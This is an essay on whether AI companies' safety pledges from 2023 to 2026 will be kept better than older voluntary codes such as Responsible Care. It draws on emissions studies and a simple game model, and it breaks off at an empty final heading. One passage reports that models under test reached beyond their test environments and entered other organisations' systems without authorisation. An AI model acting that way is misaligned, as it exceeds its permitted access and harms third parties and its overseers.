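# How AI safety pledges differ from earlier voluntary industry codes, and whether the differences favour compliance

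## What are AI safety pledges, and why compare them with older industry codes?

AI safety pledges are public promises by companies that develop artificial intelligence about how they will manage severe risks from their systems, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into other people's computers. Some are joint pledges, in which several companies sign one text, usually with a government as host. Others come from a single company, which publishes rules for testing its own models and for responding if a test finds something dangerous. The promises matter most when they come from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have signed all three main joint pledges so far.

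Each of these pledges began as a voluntary code, a set of rules that firms agree to follow although no law requires it. Industries from chemicals to clothing have written such codes for decades, often after a scandal and when legislation seemed possible. Much of what scholars have found about the results is discouraging. In studies of several codes, including the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, members did no better than non-members, or their adherence weakened where nobody enforced the rules. AI pledges date only from 2023, too recently to have a comparable record, so the older codes are worth studying for clues to how the pledges will fare. But the chemical industry of the 1990s was very different from the AI industry of 2026, and some of the differences may matter a great deal.

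### The pledges, 2023 to 2026

The first joint pledge dates from July 2023, when the Biden White House secured commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI). Apple followed in July 2024 and brought the total to sixteen, by the count of Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

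The September version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) contains eight commitments. Companies would have their own staff and outsiders "red-team" major new models, or deliberately attack them to find dangers such as help with weapons or hacking. They would share what they learned about risks with one another and with governments. They would guard the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run) and reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four concern public trust: marking AI-generated sound and images, reporting what models can and cannot do, researching societal risks such as discrimination, and building AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer detection. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

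Nobody set up a way to check whether companies kept the pledges, which Wang and colleagues call a key design flaw. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an early commentary by Ee and O'Brien, had already noted that the text didn't explicitly state how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. Under that wording, a company could test a model, find a danger, release it anyway and still have kept its promise to test.

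The Frontier AI Safety Commitments partly closed that gap. Sixteen companies made them in May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and developers. The group was more international than the one in Washington; ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* lists China's Zhipu AI alongside Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised to publish how it would measure the risks of its frontier models, to define in advance how much risk was too much, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the risk below that level. The companies also promised to assign staff and resources to this work and to be appropriately open about it with outsiders.

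The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, in which each developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for such capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. A framework usually centres on a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards or stop. In OpenAI's framework, for instance, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond the help available from 2021 tools. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Meta promised to stop development if a model reached Meta's critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the danger.

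*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. All twelve had provisions for their own revision. Twenty companies had joined the Seoul commitments by then, so by METR's count at least eight had not yet published the framework they had promised.

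The newest joint pledge is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed on September 29, 2026. It is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred name for AI, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents that summer in which models under test reached beyond their test environments, and in Anthropic's four cases the models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

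The Joint Commitment has four points:

1. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
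4. A committee of independent board members receives all the reports and oversees the response.

The White House announced no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The phrase "morally binding" is Trump's. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays press reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, one of the signatories, came up with the pledge and circulated the draft. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed pledges in both 2023 and 2024, sent people to the White House lunch but did not sign this one. The original text had no deadlines, but the six companies agreed to some in early December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, they are to have an internal monitoring team, an external auditor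 and a published timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have a first compliance review by the board committee. The pledge is still voluntary.

### Four findings that pass for decay

Compliance decay is a fall over time in how fully firms do what a code required when they joined. The term covers both firms doing less and firms changing the code so that it requires less. Discussions of voluntary codes often confuse compliance decay with other disappointing results, so it helps to distinguish four findings.

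In the simplest case, companies adhere less to a pledge over time. A company that red-teamed every major model in the year it signed might test only some of its major models three years later. To show this decline, a researcher has to measure the same companies against the same text at least twice.

The claim that members do no better than non-members is a separate one, because it may have been true from the day of signing. It can also be true when every member complies fully, since a code may ask only for what firms would have done anyway. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the signatories of the Joint Commitment were already taking some of its steps in some form, or had promised them before. To that extent, a company can comply fully without the pledge having changed what it does.

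Late joiners may also do less than early ones. Suppose seven founders each carry out 80 percent of a code, and nine companies that join later each carry out 40 percent. The average drops from 80 to 57.5 percent when the newcomers join. This would look just like decay, although no company has changed its behaviour.

The White House commitments may be a real case of this. Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own public documents, up to the end of 2024, for evidence of each. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI, one of the first seven signatories, scored 83 percent, while Apple, the last to sign, scored 13 percent. Earlier signatories generally tended to score higher, but it is hard to tell how much of this is due to timing. The six highest scorers all signed in the first round, but they were also the six members of the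 Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, so it is almost impossible to separate the effect of signing early from that of being a leading developer in these data. Apple had also had only about five months to act on the commitments by the end of 2024. Some commitments were also a poor fit for the later signatories. The average score for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, with eleven companies at zero, and several of the signatories largely do not develop models.

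The scores are also an imperfect measure of adherence. A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so some companies may have done more than they published. Because the study covers one period and no non-signatories, it cannot show whether adherence fell or whether signatories did better than other companies.

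Finally, firms can loosen the code. A company may then comply fully with the current text while no longer meeting the original, and anyone who scores companies against the latest version will miss this. Other changes can widen a code's scope. In July 2023 the White House commitments applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, whereas the September wording applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. The September promise was wider for a company some way behind the leaders, because its next model might never have come under the July wording.

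Strictly speaking, only falling adherence and a loosened code count as decay. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Screening new members might keep out weak late joiners, but it would not stop a founding member from rewriting its promise.

### When a finding about one industry holds for another

A disanalogy is a difference between two cases that may stop a finding about one from holding for the other. Chemical plants and AI laboratories differ in many ways, but most of those differences are irrelevant here. A finding carries over from one industry to another only if the mechanism that produced it does. One can test this by identifying the mechanism, working out what conditions it needed, and checking whether they hold in the new case.

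Suppose the members of a paint makers' code pollute as much as other firms because they free ride, enjoying the good name the code brings while leaving others to do the work it requires. This can happen only if buyers and officials give every member about the same credit and nobody checks which members do the work. Whether the product is paint or an AI model affects neither condition, so that difference is no reason to disregard the finding when considering AI pledges. An outside auditor would be a relevant difference, because examining each member and publishing the results removes the second condition and so prevents this kind of free riding.

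By this test, a finding that rests on free riding should apply more readily to the White House commitments of 2023, which had no such check, than to the Joint Commitment of 2026, whose third point provides for an auditor. It is unclear whether the auditor will prevent free riding. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the text does not define who qualifies to do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could fulfil the same commitment with very different levels of rigour. (Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and has an interest in stricter rules, but the text does lack these definitions.) The December deadlines require the companies to hire an auditor but, as Stan notes, set no date for the auditor to finish. If the audits are narrow, or if nobody outside the company learns the results, free riding remains possible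 and the old finding still applies.

The weak step in the test is usually identifying the mechanism. A study may establish that members did no better than outsiders without establishing why, and several mechanisms with different conditions may fit the same numbers. Readers can also conclude too much when a condition fails. If free riding cannot work among AI companies, a study of free riding elsewhere is not evidence either way about whether they will keep their promises. They might still break them for some other reason.

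AI pledges differ from the older codes in six ways that plausibly affect compliance, and each could help or hurt it. Frontier developers are few and closely watched, which makes a broken promise easier to spot but also makes it easier for all of them to relax their standards together. Their promises are vague, and the company that made them can often rewrite them, whether to repair a bad rule or to drop a burdensome one. The pledges are meant to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened, so nobody can count incidents as they can with chemical spills, though the higher stakes may make companies more careful. Capabilities change fast, which can make a pledge outdated within months, but an alarming test result can also renew attention to it. Employees may expose a breach, unless fear for their jobs keeps them quiet. Laws now back some of the promises that companies wrote for themselves, which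 gives those promises force but also gives companies a reason to promise less.

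## What did studies of earlier codes find, and under what conditions?

Much of the evidence against voluntary codes comes from American environmental programmes of the 1990s. Large factories and power stations had to report their emissions to the federal government, which gave researchers better records than exist for most other industries and let them compare companies that joined a programme with similar companies that stayed out.

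### Responsible Care and toxic emissions

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade association of the US chemical industry, created Responsible Care in October 1989. Five years earlier, a chemical release at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so even a careful company could do little about this on its own.

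Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, which had ten guiding principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities but not results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but specified no amount. King and Lenox noted in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could comply by designing a cleaner production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each year, companies assessed their own progress and sent the association the results, signed by the chief executive. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to revoke the membership of persistent offenders, but it had not expelled anyone.

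King and Lenox asked whether a code could work on these terms. Some scholars thought it could, because lagging companies would feel embarrassed in front of their peers, managers would adopt new values, and members would learn from one another. But many economists expected companies to take the credit without doing the work.

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of the toxic chemicals that factories release. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of those firms, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. A pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of isopropyl alcohol, so King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity. They then estimated the normal emissions for a plant of each size and branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below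 that level. They compared how fast members' and non-members' scores improved.

Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant in the main comparison but not in a second one using fixed effects, which had little data because it relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were fairly confident that Responsible Care had not made its members improve faster, but much more cautious about claiming that it had slowed them down. Their main company-level model explained only about 7 percent of the variation in improvement, partly because emissions tend to drop suddenly when a plant installs new equipment and then stay flat for years.

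King and Lenox also compared the years before and after Responsible Care's launch. From 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement was about 11 percentage points higher than before, while members' was less than 2 points higher. They suggest this may be because the programme drew critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, Responsible Care did some good, but comparing members with non-members would count that against it. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period.

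King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. They proposed that "informed outsiders" should impose these sanctions, meaning people outside the trade association who can investigate each company's performance. They contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's own safety body, which the scholar Joseph Rees had judged highly successful. The institute oversaw fewer companies, and a government regulator could punish those that ignored it. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on comparing two cases that differ in several ways. Responsible Care had no real sanctions during the period they studied, so King and Lenox could not observe the effect of sanctions.

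### Was it the code or the companies that joined?

Comparisons between members and non-members of a voluntary code are hard to interpret because companies choose whether to join. King and Lenox found that companies with high emissions for their size and sector were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. A company with old equipment might join because it is struggling to cut pollution and wants advice. If it still pollutes more than its competitors five years later, the cause may be the equipment rather than the code. Another company might join to publicise a clean-up it had already decided on, and researchers would then credit the code with cuts that would have happened anyway.

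Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this problem in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by using instrumental variables. An instrument affects whether a company joins but has no other effect on the outcome. In one of their examples, local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. It would then cost Dow less to meet the requirements of Responsible Care, because it has to do some of the work anyway, so it is more likely to join. Membership applies to the whole company, including a plant in Louisiana, but the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to change anything there. If Louisiana plants whose owners joined for reasons like this pollute either more or less than equivalent plants, the programme is the likely cause.

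For companies with several plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the characteristics of each plant's sister plants as instruments. For the full sample, which included companies with only one plant, they used two others: whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, and how common participation was in its branch of the industry.

The 2013 version covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the effect was equal to nearly four years of that decline. Membership also raised pollution intensity, which accounts for the scale of a plant's operations, by 15.1 percent.

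The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. In an earlier draft, with 2,735 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no statistically significant difference in their main estimates, and the plausible range for pollution intensity ran from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. The method also assumes that sister plants do not share pollution-cutting technology. If Dow applied in Louisiana what it had learned in New Jersey, the New Jersey plant would be a poor instrument. Statistical tests gave no sign of this problem, but such tests cannot prove that an instrument is good. Neither version of the paper showed that membership reduced pollution on average, which is consistent with King and Lenox's findings. Both pairs of researchers studied only emissions, but research on accidents at members' plants has been more favourable to the programme.

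### Early and late joiners among electric utilities

The Climate Challenge was an agreement between the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry to limit greenhouse gases. Each utility that joined set its own target for the year 2000 and reported its progress every year. It faced no penalty for missing the target and could leave at any time.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large utilities. Sixty-two joined a voluntary agreement at an official ceremony in March 1995, after helping to write its rules during more than a year of negotiations. Another 21 joined later, and 49 never did. Delmas and Montes-Sancho used each utility's characteristics to estimate how likely it was to join early, late or not at all, then used those estimates to compare the three groups' carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity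 from 1996 to 2000.

Members as a whole did no better than non-members, but early joiners did significantly better. Delmas and Montes-Sancho estimated the relative reduction in emissions at 14.1 percent for early joiners and 1.6 percent for all members together. They found no significant difference between late joiners and utilities that stayed out, but with only 21 late joiners they could easily have missed a moderate one.

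Early and late joiners had different reasons for joining. Early joiners tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws. They spent more on dealing with regulators, were more prominent in their local markets, and had already invested more in pollution controls. If the government later capped emissions, a utility with early cuts on record might get credit for them. Late joiners had invested less in pollution controls than even the utilities that never joined. But staying out had begun to draw criticism, and joining was an easy way to avoid it. One non-profit group put the utility Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters partly because it had not joined the Climate Challenge. By October 1996 the Department of Energy had also announced that members' pledges added up to almost half of the cuts the United States had promised internationally, so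 newcomers might well have thought the programme would look successful whatever they did.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho call this symbolic cooperation, a form of decoupling, in which a company's actual practice differs from its formal policy. The same pattern may explain the low scores of some later signatories of the White House AI commitments. That comparison calls for caution, because the utilities' joining dates mostly reflected how much pressure they were under and what they had already done, and did not themselves cause good or bad behaviour.

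### Free riding and adverse selection, step by step

Free riding arises because the company that pays for good behaviour gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a chemical company can spend $1 million on cleaner equipment, which would bring the industry $3 million in better reputation and avoided regulation. In an industry of 100 equal companies, each gets $30,000 of that benefit, so the company that bought the equipment is $970,000 worse off. If all 100 companies bought it, each would be $2 million better off. But whatever the others do, each company is better off not buying it.

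In general, the purchase pays for itself only if *B*/*n* is greater than *c*, where *B* is the benefit to the whole industry, *n* is the number of equal companies and *c* is the cost. With two companies instead of 100, each gets $1.5 million and the purchase makes sense. It also makes sense for a company large enough to receive 40 percent of the benefit, or $1.2 million, even if its smaller competitors do nothing. King and Lenox cite DuPont as a company with so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it would join Responsible Care regardless of free riders.

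If nobody checks compliance with a code, this incentive remains as strong as before, because a company gets the credit as soon as it signs. Companies that would willingly comply may also lose patience when they see competitors saving money. For this reason, the Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care, argues that voluntary compliance by most companies may depend on forcing the code on the few that free ride. Compliant companies do not always leave, however. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that early joiners may have put up with symbolic members rather than quit, because leaving would have attracted attention and might even have brought down the agreement.

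Adverse selection is the tendency of a code without entry checks to attract the companies that most need its protection. Outsiders often cannot tell a clean company from a dirty one, and a code gives both the same label. The label is more useful to a dirty company, because campaigners, regulators and lawyers are more likely to target such a company. After an accident, it might cite its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. Dirty companies are therefore more likely to join. As more of them do, the label becomes a worse guide to quality, and clean companies have less reason to keep it.

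King and Lenox found that companies with high emissions were over-represented among the members of Responsible Care in 1990. But they found no sign that the membership got dirtier between 1991 and 1996, or that clean companies left during those years to protect their names.

Both mechanisms depend on outsiders being unable to judge each member's performance. Chemical companies' emissions were public, but the raw figures were hard to use. King and Lenox had to adjust them for toxicity, plant size and type of product before they could tell which companies were doing well, and few customers or local reporters would have gone to that trouble.

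### The threat of regulation

The utilities created the Climate Challenge largely to avoid regulation. The Clinton administration was considering a system of tradable emissions credits, and the Department of Energy said openly that "an effective voluntary effort may negate the need for legislation or regulation". The bargain in Germany was more explicit. In 1995 its main industry associations promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent from 1990 levels by 2005, and in return the government signalled that it would hold off on an energy tax.

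The threat of regulation gives an industry a reason to write a code, but it does not necessarily give each company a reason to follow it. If no law is passed, companies that ignored the code benefit along with those that followed it, which invites free riding. The threat is stronger when it falls on individual companies, as it did on utilities that faced hostile politicians in their own states. Those utilities tended to join early, and the early joiners were the ones that cut emissions.

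The threat also has to be believable. *Regulatory Commitment to Negotiated Agreements* (Delmas and Terlaak, 2002) compared agreements between companies and regulators in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France, and found that the parties put them into practice where regulators could commit credibly to the objectives. This was harder where political power was fragmented and many groups had access to policymaking, because a regulator there cannot easily promise what the government will do next. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) likewise note that policymaking in Japan and Europe lets regulators encourage companies to adopt voluntary programmes by threatening stricter rules. Results from American programmes may therefore be a poor guide to countries where the government can make a more believable threat.

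### What sanctions and audits changed

The association gradually tightened its oversight of Responsible Care after King and Lenox's data began, as Nash describes in *Industry Codes of Practice*. At first members had no deadline for implementing the code's practices, and only a hired consultant knew how individual companies were doing. In 1996 the board told members to implement every practice by the end of 1999 and began passing the names of laggards to one of its committees. In 2000 it decided to rank members on some aspects of their performance and circulate the ranking among them. Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure, but the association maintained that it had expelled none.

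The National Association of Chemical Distributors went further and suspended several members that missed the first deadline for assessing themselves in 1992. It ended the membership of three that refused to have their policies checked, and later removed nine that refused an on-site audit. The distributors had a commercial reason to be strict, because Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check how distributors handled their products, and a manufacturer could take its business elsewhere. So a trade association can punish its members if their business partners care about the result. But Nash noted that researchers had not yet tested whether this stricter code improved environmental performance.

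There is better evidence on audits. From 2005 Responsible Care required its members to obtain certification from an independent third party, which was close to what critics had asked for. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions.

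The type of audit may explain this. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of that work, explained that certification required companies to have processes for setting and assessing environmental goals, but set no level of environmental performance. A company could pass with a well-run system and modest goals. The programme still uses outside auditors, who audit nearly 1,200 facilities, according to *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) by the American Chemistry Council, formerly the Chemical Manufacturers Association. AI companies that hire auditors under the Joint Commitment could have the same problem if the auditors only confirm that controls exist.

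Audits have looked more useful under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that also relies on outside auditors. In what the 2013 draft calls the two most systematic studies of the standard, Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006) both found that certified facilities cut their pollution more than uncertified ones. Responsible Care modelled its certification on ISO 14001, so it is unclear why the results differ.

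### Did adherence decay?

These comparisons of members with non-members measured emissions rather than adherence itself. A company could follow every practice in the Responsible Care codes and still cut its emissions more slowly than a competitor. Nash summarises the closest evidence on adherence, which came from interviews at 16 mid-sized companies in 1995. At some companies, Responsible Care had led to little more than written records of existing practices, while at others senior managers took an active part and committed significant resources. All 16 had started to audit the safety of the carriers that transported their chemicals. The researchers studied the companies only once, so their findings cannot show whether adherence was rising or falling.

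The emissions data do not show the codes' effect declining over time either. Members of Responsible Care improved at about the same rate before and after the launch, with no early burst of effort that later faded. In their working draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger divided the years into blocks and found no period in which members' plants were significantly cleaner than equivalent non-member plants. For the Climate Challenge, Delmas and Montes-Sancho cite an evaluation of its first years by Welch, Mazur and Bretschneider, who found no significant difference between members and non-members from 1995 to 1997. On this evidence, the codes had little effect on members' average emissions from the start. Where Responsible Care itself changed, it became stricter.

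The idea that compliance declines over time is therefore partly an inference from companies' incentives. When an industry launches a code, the scandal is recent and lawmakers are paying attention. Later, press coverage fades, and if the code has persuaded lawmakers to hold back, regulation becomes less likely too. Companies can still save money by ignoring the code, so one would expect more of them to do so. This is plausible and fits the behaviour of the late joiners in the Climate Challenge, but none of these studies tested it by measuring compliance repeatedly.

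Comparisons with non-members can also make a code look worse than it was. Vidovic and colleagues report in their 2013 draft that government rules covered 75 percent of the original Responsible Care activities by 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988. The law therefore required non-members to do much of what members had promised, so the gap between the two groups could have shrunk even if every member had complied with the code.

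The table lists the conditions behind each finding. Signing a code and doing little was profitable because there were many companies, outsiders could not easily judge their performance, and there were no sanctions. Researchers could detect this because the codes were fairly fixed and the outcomes were measurable. If AI pledges lack these two features, companies may shirk just as much, and the shirking will be harder to detect.

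| Finding | Likely mechanism | Conditions that allowed it | What made it detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox: members of Responsible Care improved no faster than non-members | Free riding on a shared reputation | Many firms, weak visibility, no sanction | Public emissions data, and codes that stayed in place for years |
| King and Lenox: companies with high emissions were more likely to be members | Adverse selection | No check on entry, weak visibility | Emissions data for members and non-members |
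| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger: members' plants polluted more than equivalent plants | Membership as a substitute for cutting pollution | Weak visibility, no required audit, no sanction | Emissions data over 14 years, and instruments for the decision to join |
| Delmas and Montes-Sancho: early joiners cut emissions, while late joiners showed no measurable difference from non-members | Symbolic cooperation by companies under less pressure | Many firms, entry open after the launch, self-set targets, no sanction | Known joining dates, a fixed end date and measured emissions |
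| Vidovic and colleagues: mandatory certification had no discernible effect on emissions | Auditors checked management systems, not results | No required level of emissions | Data from before and after the rule changed |

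## Do fewer and more visible firms keep their promises better?

Responsible Care had about 160 member firms in 1996, and most of the public could not tell one chemical company from another. Only six companies signed the Joint Commitment in 2026, and reporters follow all of them closely. If free riding weakened the chemical industry's code, AI companies might keep their pledges better, since a member of a group of six would find it hard to shirk unnoticed.

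### The argument for small groups

The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In a small group, each member gets a larger share of the benefit from its own good behaviour. The others also notice if one member stops contributing and may stop too, so each has to consider how the rest will react. Small groups also reach agreements more easily.

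The larger share of the benefit that each company gets in a small industry gives AI companies only a limited incentive to keep their pledges. In the earlier example, a company could spend $1 million on equipment that would benefit its whole industry by $3 million. If the industry had six equal companies, which is few for a trade association, each would get $500,000 of the benefit, and the buyer would lose $500,000. With three equal companies, the buyer would break even. It would come out ahead only if there were fewer than three companies or if it was much bigger than the others.

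The case therefore depends mainly on members noticing what the others do. Some AI promises are easy to monitor. If a company promises to publish a safety report with every major model and then releases a model without one, outsiders will know that day. But other promises are hard to check, however famous the company is. Outsiders can't easily see who has access to a model's weights, or how carefully the company tested a model that it uses only internally.

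A group needs more than the ability to see breaches. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that shared fisheries, forests and groundwater, and found that they could govern themselves when they were able to negotiate common rules, observe compliance and enforce it, as Barnett and King recount in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008). Having few members clearly helps with negotiation and usually with observation, but less obviously with enforcement.

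### When one company's accident hurts the others

Companies have a reason to police one another if the public blames the whole industry for one company's mistake. Barnett and King tested whether this happened in the US chemical industry. They examined 92 accidents that injured or killed someone between 1980 and 2000, and a sample of 735 firms with chemical operations. For each accident, they compared how the other firms' shares moved over the next five days with how they would normally have moved, given how the whole stock market moved.

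Before the Bhopal disaster, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same branch of the industry by about 0.3 percent. The drop was about 1.1 percent between Bhopal and the launch of Responsible Care, and negligible after the launch. The firms that had the accidents lost about 1 percent on average over the whole period. The models explained only 1 to 2 percent of the variation in share prices, which is unsurprising because many other things affect them. Barnett and King also tested whether investors had simply worried less as time passed after Bhopal, and found no significant effect.

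These results support the idea that chemical companies shared a reputation, and so had a stake in their competitors' safety. Responsible Care reduced the damage that accidents at member firms did to the rest of the industry. But non-members benefited as much as members, so a company could enjoy the protection without joining.

The protection may also have had little to do with safety. King and Lenox had already found that members cut their emissions no faster than other companies. Barnett and King suggest that the programme worked through outreach, as members gave thousands of plant tours, met local officials and coordinated their response when something went wrong. This is a hypothesis, because they did not measure the outreach directly. If they are right, a shared reputation can lead an industry to spend money on reassuring people while its plants pollute as much as before. AI companies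 could do the same, since a White House signing ceremony may reassure lawmakers whether or not any company changes how it tests its models.

Visibility also makes companies share a reputation less, because they share one only to the extent that observers cannot judge them separately. If everybody can tell Anthropic from Meta, each company will take the blame for its own failures, which gives it a good reason to behave well but less reason to police the others.

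Even famous companies may suffer for their competitors' mistakes. Barnett and King cite a study of car recalls by Jarrell and Peltzman, who found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled vehicles, General Motors lost more of its share value than the company making the recall. The American car industry had only a few companies, all well known. AI may be similar. Three of the six companies that signed the Joint Commitment had disclosed incidents with their models that summer, but the other three signed too. This is weak evidence of shared blame, because the companies may have had other reasons for accepting an invitation from the president.

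### Aviation and nuclear power

Aviation and nuclear power, where companies are prominent and accidents can be disastrous, offer a more hopeful comparison. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied voluntary safety schemes in both industries, using regulatory documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories. They concluded that industry consortia had been key to improving safety in both. They drew eight lessons for AI, four from each industry, and argued that groups such as the Frontier Model Forum could use AI companies' expertise and resources to address emerging risks.

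American nuclear operators believed that they shared a fate. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." But nuclear operators also need a government licence to run their reactors, and airlines need government permission to fly. The voluntary schemes in these industries added to a system in which a regulator could already shut a company down. King and Lenox attributed the nuclear institute's success to this regulatory power and to the smaller number of companies.

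Simpson and colleagues address two of their seven recommendations to national regulators, which suggests that they do not expect AI companies to manage this alone either. The two industries are therefore good evidence that a small group of companies can improve safety when a regulator backs it. They do not show how much such a group would achieve without a regulator, which is closer to the situation of the companies that signed the Joint Commitment.

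### How much temptation can visibility resist?

A simple repeated game can show how the benefit of visibility compares with the temptation to break a pledge. Suppose a pledge is worth *b* to a company in every period that it holds, perhaps because customers trust the company more and it can count on its competitors not to cut corners. The company can break the pledge for a one-off gain of *g*, for instance by skipping two months of testing to release a model ahead of a competitor. The other companies detect the breach with probability *p*, and if they do, the pledge collapses permanently from the next period.

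The company cares somewhat less about the future than about the present, so it counts each dollar in the next period as worth *d* dollars now, where *d* is between 0 and 1. A dollar two periods away is worth *d*², and so on. If the pledge collapses, the company loses *db* + *d*²*b* + *d*³*b* and so on without end, which adds up to *db*/(1 − *d*). Because this happens only if the others detect the breach, the expected loss is *p* times as large. The company keeps its pledge if

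*p* × *d* × *b* / (1 − *d*) ≥ *g*

The same condition applies to a company that plans to break the pledge in every period until it is caught. Each breach offers the same gain at the same risk, so if the first is not worthwhile, later ones are not either.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *b* is 1 and *d* is 0.9, so that the company loses 9 in total if it loses the pledge. If outsiders detect 90 percent of breaches, the company will keep its pledge unless it could gain more than 8.1 by breaking it. If they detect only 30 percent, it will break the pledge for any gain above 2.7. Tripling the detection rate therefore triples the gain the company will turn down, which is the simplest argument that small, prominent industries keep their pledges better.

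However, even if outsiders detect every breach, the company will break its pledge if it gains more than nine periods of the pledge's benefits by doing so. The gain may well be that large in AI, where several companies are racing to build what they expect to be the most valuable technology in history. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). A company that expects a competitor to overtake it soon will also have a lower *d*, so a smaller gain will be enough for it to break the pledge.

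The model also favours visibility by assuming that every detected breach has consequences. Suppose outsiders still detect 90 percent of breaches, but competitors, customers and officials react to only 30 percent of those. The largest gain the company will resist is then 0.9 × 0.3 × 9, or 2.43. This is slightly lower than the figure for the company that hides most of its breaches but faces consequences for every one that is detected.

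Other AI companies may not react if one member breaks the pledge. If they punished it by abandoning the pledge themselves, they would lose the pledge's benefits too, so they may prefer to overlook the breach or quietly agree to weaker rules. A company also has little to gain from keeping its promises if it thinks the others are about to break theirs. In a small group, each member accounts for a large part of the pledge's value, so one departure can change everyone's expectations. Having few members therefore makes it easier for companies to hold one another to a standard, but also easier for all of them to drop it.

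### Scores of the White House signatories

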